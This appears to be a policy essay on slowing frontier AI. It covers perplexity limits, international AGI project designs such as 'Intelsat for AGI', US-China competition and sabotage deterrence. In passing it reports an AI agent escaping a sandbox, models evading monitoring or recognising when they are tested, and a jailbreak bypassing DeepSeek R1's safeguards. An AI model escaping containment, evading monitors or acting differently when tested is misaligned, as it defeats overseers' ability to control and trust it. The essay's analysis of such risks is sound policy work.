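*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists and assesses four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names. Scores are hard to compare between companies. They are not tied to the evaluations that anyone could act on. They miss advances made outside pretraining. Finally, loss cannot fall to zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go.

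Loss per token can't be compared directly across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Under a limit that bars losses below 0.68, only the second company would appear to be in violation. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They are probably right, since an outside body could test every model on the same text and divide the loss by the number of characters. For now, the published curves use different data and units, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only their shapes are comparable.

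A model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. Suppose two models take a test of ten yes-or-no questions. One gives every correct answer a probability of 0.51, so it gets them all right, with a perplexity of 1.96. The other gives nine correct answers a probability of 0.99 and the tenth only 0.4. It gets one wrong, but its perplexity is just 1.11 because it is so confident in the other nine. OpenAI's first principle also requires a comparison with people, which perplexity does not provide. It could show that one model is ahead of another, but not how far either exceeds human ability.

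Later training is the most damaging weakness of a perplexity cap. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Almost all the progress between them came after pretraining, so a cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have blocked very little of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so a cap would be much more restrictive today, although the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

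Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the comparison between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 for capability. Another Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), notes that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that companies would respond to such a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

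Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining. He examined 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how fast their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose with perplexity held constant. They rose 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. This suggests a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75% of the normal rate. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies directly to the leading companies. They would surely move people and chips into later training if pretraining were capped, so the true slowdown would probably be smaller. Still, halving the speed of progress would be a large change compared with the effect of any measure now in force.

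A company could make its model's score worse without making the model less useful. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler change could also work. If a model with a loss of 0.69 gave one token in a hundred a probability of one in a billion, its loss would rise to about 0.89, well outside the window. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden ability. They would find it harder to judge whether a company had an honest reason for changing its training objective.

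A limit on finished models doesn't stop researchers from discovering better methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's researchers cite in one estimate, they would be nine times as efficient after a two-year cap. Anyone who then broke the limit or stole the methods could get ahead very quickly. Larsen and colleagues call this an *overhang* and note that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. They think the extra time is worth having unless the faster progress afterward does more harm than the delay did good, and governments could lift a limit gradually to make that progress less abrupt. They would also restrict progress in pretraining methods. That fixes much of the problem, but it brings pacing close to the research restrictions that make MIRI's draft treaty so hard for a democracy to accept.

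Larsen and colleagues still judge that even a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, would do more good than harm. Even an imperfect limit could set a precedent for later rules to improve on. Kaplan would add three measurements: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions make sense because a company could satisfy any single measure while the danger grew in ways that measure doesn't capture. But more measures mean more to argue about, and a developer that wants to continue can always point to the one on which it looks safest.

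### What companies have done alone

Both companies have made some sacrifices without waiting for a common rule. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an AI from other systems. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It had already suspended part of its training for two weeks that summer, after the Hugging Face incident.

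These pauses show that a leading developer can stop when something has visibly gone wrong, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for long, or as a precaution, while competitors carried on. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and had started working with them by November. Amodei sees such moves as part of a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. The exchange of data on loss fits this theory. OpenAI published its curve on November 22, knowing this gave rivals a clearer picture of its position. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and it did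 so twelve days after OpenAI's post.

Publishing a chart is much easier than slowing down, however. Anthropic's curve included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above the company's best public one. So Anthropic's models kept getting more capable after its chief executive called for a slower pace. This is consistent with his position, since he always said that a slower pace would take coordination and would not mean halting technical progress. But it suggests that setting a good example will not be enough to slow frontier development.

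### Who would set the limits and enforce them

The two companies' plans differ most in how much they leave to government.

| | OpenAI, November 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is limited | How far AI may exceed people, in successive thresholds | How soon a much stronger model may help build the next, and risky training |
| Who sets the limit | Developers by agreement, with society deciding how far AI should go | Lawmakers |
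| Who enforces it | Nobody named | The government, with evaluators inside the companies |
| Who is covered | Every frontier developer that agrees | Frontier developers within the law's reach; China only through a separate agreement |

Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The first omission is easier to defend than the others. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what new abilities lie in the window he describes, so any exact limit would be partly arbitrary, and several OpenAI employees said they were not making a specific proposal yet. Developers could also start without a theory of where the danger begins, by freezing perplexity at the level of the best existing model and negotiating from there. Choosing that level would be contentious because it would lock in the current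 leader's advantage, but it would not require a scientific breakthrough.

The lack of an enforcer is more serious. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms implies that restraint often lasts only if each firm learns soon enough that the other has cheated. If a company reports its own score, using its own data and tokens, its rivals have little to rely on. Larsen and colleagues therefore make their support conditional on "a reasonable third party" judging compliance. OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when it wanted an international inspectorate, and in June 2026, when Altman and Pachocki asked for an international organization able to slow frontier development. The November proposal would be much stronger if it named such a body, or a national regulator that could act sooner.

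Amodei's evaluators could fill part of the gap, because with an employee's access they could read the training code and check whether a company had reported its perplexity score honestly. They could not punish anybody, so a government would still have to act on their reports. The companies could start from the White House Accord, in which, as Altman points out, they agreed to establish safety standards and best practices.

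Even with an enforcer, somebody must decide when a company may cross a limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody has a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find one soon. He prefers caps on compute or delays in deployment, which slow development without depending on a safety test. OpenAI's milestone of a better monitor is at least more definite than the "broad scientific consensus" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. But developers would have to test that monitor on models below the limit and then trust it on models above the limit, which Pachocki himself expects to be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

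## The case for building it in one international project

Shared limits work only if every developer keeps to them, so some people would prefer to have just one developer. If many countries jointly owned the only project training the most capable AI, the project could stop for six months to fix a safety problem without a rival overtaking it. The idea goes back at least to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international ownership of atomic energy, and OpenAI suggested a joint government project for AI in 2023. The drawback is that a sole developer would have a monopoly over AI, so most of the design work goes into deciding who controls the project.

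The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies how society should handle very advanced AI. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium of countries that built the first global communications satellite network. He defines "AGI" more strictly than usual, as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. He expects the project to go on to build superintelligence.

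### Who would own it

Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because MacAskill wants China to be able to join. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and become ordinary members.

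Voting power would depend on share ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals could buy shares, but only countries could vote.

The United States could therefore settle everyday questions alone, and nobody could settle anything against its wishes. Major decisions, including which company to hire, what principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could block such a decision. The United States and its eight co-founders would together have 67% of the votes, barely enough to pass one without other members.

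The draft treaty attached to the note leaves out the condition about founders. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were no longer counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining points, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions by itself. Adding one sentence to the treaty would fix this.

### The monopoly and its benefits

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved and inspectors could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. This limit is 1,000 times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. It may be too high to give the project a monopoly, because a company could train models comparable to most of the 2026 Claude models without approval. The project could lower the limit as methods improved, and would probably have to lower it immediately.

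The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than employ a large research staff of its own. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, while other people want a ban or a slower pace. MacAskill accepts the earlier date because the project would gain a lead long enough to pause and resume development when it chose. He thinks time is most valuable once AI systems can do safety research themselves, even if they are imperfectly aligned. MIRI's researchers would reject this plan, since they don't expect AI to solve alignment safely.

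Countries that stayed out would remain in good standing if they verifiably kept below the training limit and did not attack members. They would get access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10% of equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9% of the project. If annual profits reached $5 trillion, the 10% would be worth $500 billion a year, roughly what the Windfall Clause would raise from a company of that size. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

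### Keeping the leading country from taking over

MacAskill wants several governments to own the project mainly because governments that fear one another are more likely to insist on checks on its power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. Whoever ran the project would decide what its AI obeyed, and that AI might be able to disarm other countries and stop them from building their own. No company's board has ever had to govern that kind of power, and a single government might abuse it.

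The plan contains four such checks:

- The AI's basic principles must prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person.
- Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.
- The leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that shut the data centers down.
- The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece of the key, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them.

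The last check relies on a technique called secret sharing. If the secret is the number 7, the project could draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give three countries one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the y-axis at 7. One country alone learns nothing, because a line through its single point could cross the axis anywhere. With a more complicated curve, six of the nine founders would have to combine their points to find the secret. But the project would have to decrypt a model to run it, so secret sharing protects a stored model much better than one already running in a data center in Texas.

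The kill switches would matter more in that case, but MacAskill suspects the United States would refuse them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the note, suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. That would punish an American takeover but might not stop it, since half of the chips would still be in the United States.

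### What happened to America's votes in Intelsat

MacAskill chose Intelsat as a model because the United States shared a technology it could have kept to itself. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes how this happened. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

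Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with just over 60% of the votes. New members could together receive no more than 17%, so the American share could never fall below about half. But important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts and launches, so Europe could not block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

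The Europeans had accepted these terms on condition that everyone would renegotiate later. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, gave every country one vote in an assembly and left the main business to a board with weighted votes (United Nations, 1981). No board member could cast more than 40% of the total. Substantive decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes and at least four board members, or the support of all but three members regardless of voting weight. A country with 40% could still block most decisions, but not if nearly everyone opposed it. COMSAT also lost its role as the system's manager after a six-year transition.

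The American share kept shrinking as other countries used the satellites more. COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994), the company's annual report, gives its investment share as 21.9% in 1992 and 20.2% in 1994, when Intelsat had 131 member countries. COMSAT was still the largest owner. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after fiber-optic cables and rival satellites had taken much of its business. A report to the US Congress argued that no competitor in such a market should keep the advantages of an intergovernmental body.

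The satellite agreement is good evidence that a leading country can accept terms that reduce its power and then keep to them, but it is weaker evidence that the United States would do so with AGI. The United States expected its lead in satellites to fade, so it traded later influence for control of the early decisions. MacAskill's treaty copies this bargain, with permanent terms due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. But a country that controlled AGI might be far stronger after five years, and Forethought concedes that this would make it less willing to trade. Satellites also didn't give any member the power to ignore the others, as AGI might.

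### A laboratory or a shareholding

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a more familiar model. Its member governments fund it jointly, each has one vote on its council, and it publishes its results. A "CERN for AI" would probably look fairer to most of the world than a project in which one country holds 52%. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, agrees that it might be more acceptable to the great powers, but doubts that a laboratory with staff from many countries could keep its models from being stolen. CERN doesn't face that problem, because nobody could do much harm with its particle measurements. Building the laboratory also wouldn't stop competing projects. Governments would need a separate agreement for that, and the same agreement could support almost any kind of project.

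Bostrom's own model would require much less change. AI companies would remain private, and investors around the world, including governments, could buy shares in them. Even China could buy in, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly approximates this, since anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

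He argues that it would be fairer than an American government project. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. So by this measure, ownership would be less unequal under global capitalism than under nationalization.

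Owning shares in a company may bring little control over it. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, the last perhaps for founders and other key parties. If 1% of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. His numbers are only illustrative, but a foreign investor who wanted a say in how a company built superintelligence would need to check how votes were divided among its shares.

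Bostrom also thinks shares are safer than treaties. Britain helped to develop the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Under American law a later statute can override a treaty, whereas the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes private property, even from foreigners. That would reassure a pension fund, but money would not replace the vote that a government had invested to get. Bostrom himself mentions that the Sioux have refused payment for the Black Hills, which the United States took in breach of an 1868 treaty, because they want the land back.

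The table compares the three models. The estimates of set-up time come from *open global investment comparisons and critique*, an online guide whose compilers relied partly on their own judgment.

| | Speed | Safety | Legitimacy | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Years to set up, though the original took two; quick everyday decisions | Could pause at will if outsiders also stopped | Governments in charge, but mostly nine rich democracies | Needs the United States to share its biggest decisions |
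| CERN for AI | Years to set up; probably slow decisions | Could pause on the same condition; secrets harder to keep | Highest, if membership is wide | Lowest, since the leader gives up the most |
| Open Global Investment | Months to set up; company decisions | Depends on the host's regulation; several companies could still race | Open to anyone with savings; votes follow money | Highest, because it is close to the present |

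Open Global Investment has the best chance of happening, but it may not end the race. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Several companies would go on competing much as before. To leave only one, the American government would have to merge or suppress the others, which would be nearly as dramatic as founding an international project.

The model would also make some people extraordinarily rich. The computer scientist Wei Dai, commenting on the paper, objected that the model rewards founders and early investors for raising the risk of extinction. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for that reason when the company was worth $1 billion. Bostrom replied that these people had followed the existing rules, and that governments could add higher tax brackets for gains above, say, $1 trillion. Bostrom's reply addresses the complaint about fairness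 better than the one about incentives, because the prospect of keeping even half a trillion dollars would still encourage recklessness.

### China, secrecy and slow committees

The largest weakness in MacAskill's plan is that it leaves China out of the founding group, which he does because he presumes that the United States would not accept it. If China then carried on alone, it and the project would be in a two-way race. That might still be an improvement, since fewer competitors usually means less risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a merged Western project with a growing lead could also frighten China into attacking it.

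China could join as an ordinary member but would gain little control. Even if it bought every share on offer, it would have about 24% of the votes, and blocking a major decision takes more than a third. Bostrom's model would offer China a large financial stake, though he admits that this is not enough, at present, to make America's rivals give up their own projects. A project under the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but MacAskill thinks it would be less feasible and that disputes in the Security Council could paralyze it.

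Adding members also increases the number of people who could leak the weights. The Five Eyes countries have long shared secrets with each other, but four of the nine founders are outside that group. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a small inner circle. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes an audit team, a separate group to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development, and advance plans for what to do if the weights are stolen or insiders try to seize power. MacAskill's treaty would benefit from the risk-estimation group, because the treaty leaves the conditions for stopping to a safety policy that members have yet to write.

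MacAskill proposes to avoid slow decisions by giving other countries a say in only a few major ones. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls this the core idea of the plan, with the United States running the project day to day. The list of major decisions may still be too long, because it includes the deployment of every model, and leading companies now release new models every few weeks or months. If six governments had to approve each release, the project could fall behind a rival outside it, or its members might start approving releases without reading the test results.

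### Why the leader would share

MacAskill suggests several ways to persuade the United States to join an international project. Other countries would help pay for training runs that could cost $1 trillion each by the end of the decade, and would guarantee the United States first place in the queue for chips. Talented researchers might also prefer such a project to a purely American one. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips, or a group of democracies could threaten to start its own project, as European countries started Airbus to avoid depending on American aircraft.

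He acknowledges that many of these demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood". His design also weakens the threats, because Taiwan, which has perhaps the most leverage over chips of any country, is not a founder. Current American policy also runs counter to his proposal, since the government is wary of anything like global governance.

MacAskill hopes governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and could leave them powerless. He thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve explosively, but that they probably won't. A government convinced that AGI would bring overwhelming power might give up a lot to get its allies' help, but it might also decide not to share that power with anyone.

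His own support is tentative. He says the details are almost certainly wrong and admits that the plan leaves most of humanity underrepresented. He also worries that the project would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own progress only modestly and that ordinary commercial pressure will solve alignment. He does not currently plan to take the research further, and published it mainly so that a worked-out plan would exist if some event suddenly changed politicians' minds.

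## The case for national advantage over binding agreements

The United States would give up more than any other country under a treaty on superintelligence, and its government has repeatedly refused to consider one. A serious argument for refusing is that a government's first duty is to its own citizens, and a treaty that a rival secretly broke could leave them worse off than no treaty. Some people in the AI industry accept that argument but want an agreement with China once democracies are far enough ahead to set the terms. Others think rival states could restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening to wreck any project that got too close to superintelligence.

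### What American officials have refused

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States declined to sign, although the declaration was not binding. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Britain also declined, but it complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. A government can therefore refuse to sign because it wants more rules, as well as because it wants fewer.

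Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that September that he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". But he wanted American AI to become the global benchmark, and offered to help other countries build their own AI industries on American infrastructure. So the administration wants common standards, as long as they spread through American products. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

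Trump has been blunter. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, he said "we can put guardrails" on AI but proposed none, because "whoever wins with AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Before meeting Xi that month, he wrote that both countries wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (*Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, Naharnet, 2026). After the summit, he compared warnings about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as climate change. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not combining efforts with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

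### The objection at its strongest

The case against binding limits is stronger than these remarks suggest, beginning with the risk of cheating. If the United States stopped training larger models and China hid a data center, China would gain the larger models the treaty was meant to prevent, and no court could stop it. Amodei described relations between the two countries as a "Hobbesian international anarchy" in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He believed China had kept only some of its climate commitments. He guessed that treaties or shared goals might make AI 10% safer, which he considered worthwhile but not enough to rely on.

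Chip smuggling seems to support him. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. But the smugglers broke American rules that China never accepted, so the case is better evidence that inspectors would face skilled opponents than that Beijing breaks its promises. China also has reason to distrust the United States, as Britain had when Congress ended US-British atomic cooperation in 1946.

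Cheating on an agreement matters so much because advanced AI is so powerful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to selected partners in April 2026. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model first could use such bugs to break into other countries' power grids and banks before anyone fixed the bugs. A country that had held back its own AI development would be more exposed to these attacks.

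The democratic objection to binding agreements is that Americans can vote out a president but not the head of an international agency. The United States told the United Nations that countries should keep control over their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The objection is a good reason to refuse an agency that could write its own rules, but a weaker reason to refuse a treaty with fixed limits, which would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It also leaves out people in other countries, who would share the danger but can't vote in American elections.

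Finally, rules written early may target the wrong things. A treaty that had capped training at 10^26 FLOP a few years ago would not have covered most of the Claude models of 2026. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers were divided on whether "red lines" for automated AI research would work. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. Another worried that an early line could handicap beneficial work. A former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That trustworthiness is why people want them, since a crude rule is hard to argue with.

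This last point favors rules that officials can revise over no rules. Trump's preference for the Justice Department has a different problem, which is that prosecutors mostly act after harm has been done. That works for fraud, but it would be useless after an irreversible disaster.

The objection also depends on how likely such a disaster is, since a government has much more reason to race if it expects the winner to keep control. Trump and Kratsios are confident in racing mostly because they dismiss the risk.

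### A lead first, an agreement later

Anthropic takes the risk seriously but still wants the United States to stay ahead. Its *2028* paper describes two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and the Chinese Communist Party uses AI for censorship, surveillance and cyberattacks at home and abroad. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead.

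Amodei argued in the ChinaTalk interview that a national lead can give a country time for safety work. If two countries are level, neither can slow down without falling behind. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. A country can gain a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, so Amodei prefers to hold the rival back, mainly through *export controls*, the laws that restrict which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell abroad. He admitted that this "may be futile".

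Chips are the obvious target because China is strong in almost everything else. In December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. China also trains far more scientists and engineers. But the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and American companies were probably producing around a hundred times as many. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) therefore called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in China's ability to catch up. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced of these tools, and it cannot legally sell them to China.

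Anthropic wants Congress and the administration to close three gaps in the controls:

- Smugglers bring banned chips into China.
- Chinese companies rent the chips in other countries. American law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asia.
- Chinese developers copy American models by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs.

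Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its estimates deserve some caution. It has also given up customers for this policy by refusing to serve any company that is majority-owned from China, wherever it operates. Nvidia, which has the opposite commercial interest, argues that controls simply send Chinese buyers to Huawei. Amodei thought Nvidia was probably right over 10 to 15 years, but considered that irrelevant because he expected the critical period to be 2026 to 2030. If superintelligence takes until 2040, the controls could leave the United States facing a rival with its own complete chip industry.

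### How long a lead lasts

A simple calculation suggests how much time an advantage in chips could buy. Suppose one country has R times as much compute as another, both know the same methods, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. The country with fewer chips can match its rival's present models after

ln R / ln g years.

Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. If g is 3, the figure MIRI's researchers cite, China would lag by ln 11 / ln 3, or about 2.2 years. If China's stock of chips also doubled every year, its effective progress would be sixfold per year and the lag would shrink to 1.3 years. Anthropic's hope of a 12-to-24-month lead is therefore plausible, at least if there is no theft.

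But Chinese developers do copy, and the present lead is much shorter. Anthropic says it is "at least several months". Wildeford and Delaney, two AI policy researchers, estimated it at about six months in April 2025 and judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Amodei's six months of safety work would use up all of a six-month lead.

The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. Sam Altman has speculated about doing "a decade's worth of research in a year". At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Such rapid improvement is the best reason to think that a short lead could matter enormously, but it would also leave a developer the least time to notice that something was going wrong.

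### What a lead buys

A lead over China gives safety researchers more time only if the leader pauses to let them use it. If Anthropic alone paused for six months, OpenAI could overtake it, so somebody would have to make all the American companies pause together. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the advantage of competing with other Western companies is that "they can all be brought under the same law", but the United States has no law requiring such a pause. Trump sees the lead as a reason not to pause. He told reporters that people who want brakes are trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

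An American lead would not make Chinese AI safe either. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to prefer that American companies arrive first. But a model that helps people make weapons is just as dangerous when it arrives 18 months later, and an American lead would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of such a model. Preventing that would take persuasion, an agreement or force.

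The military value of a lead is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the fear that AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or make missile defenses impenetrable, but also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the leading country would still have to deal with a nuclear-armed China. Even a mistaken fear of losing its deterrent might lead a government to fire first in a crisis.

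In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise attribute much of the danger to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that a country could absorb a rival's breakthrough without panicking. Jackson adds that resilience could decide the longer competition, in which a country that avoids accidents may overtake one that rushed. This reasoning weakens the case for a race, although resilience would not help anyone if a rival's first superintelligence escaped.

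### Whether seeking a lead makes agreement harder

Anthropic expects a weaker China to negotiate more seriously because it would have less hope of winning and the United States would have something to offer, such as chips. But that bargain requires the leading country to want a deal, and countries usually have less reason to share the further ahead they get. Trump's refusal to "open it up" is an example. China would also be reluctant to sign a treaty that kept it in second place, especially after years of controls designed to put it there.

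*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could create the rival it was meant to beat. Chhabra thinks China's leadership wants dominance and rejects coexistence. Both could be partly true, since a government can want to lead in AI products and chips without committing everything to superintelligence. On either view, export controls are easier to defend than a sprint because they slow one side without speeding up the other, though Beijing still sees them as hostile.

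Amodei himself said that two rival powers could hold back if they saw truly compelling evidence that AI threatened civilization, so an agreement might not depend on one country gaining a lead. He told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their "number one task", and researchers can do that without either country winning first.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that rivals would let anyone keep a decisive lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed about to gain total dominance. Since every leading project would be vulnerable, no state could safely make a bid for superintelligence. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM),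 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage would fill a gap that Tan identifies in the comparison with nuclear weapons. In a simple model of nuclear deterrence, a first strike is worth launching only if the value of victory exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. With I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.5, victory must be worth more than 120. If retaliation would be ten times as destructive, it must be worth more than 1,020. The threat of a worse war therefore makes an attack less attractive. Nobody can retaliate after losing a race to superintelligence, at least in Tan's model, so the loser would have to act before the race ended.

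The attacks would follow an *escalation ladder*, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks. If those failed, a state could move up to missile strikes on data centers and eventually to attacks on unrelated targets. The threat works only if states can see a dangerous project in time, believe that the other side can and will attack it, and know roughly what would provoke an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare these conditions with the ones that made nuclear deterrence stable.

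| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | An uncertain point in gradual progress |
| Can the other side see it? | Yes, missiles are visible | Perhaps not, if work is hidden or spread out |
| Would the response succeed? | Almost certainly | Unknown; owners can rebuild data centers |
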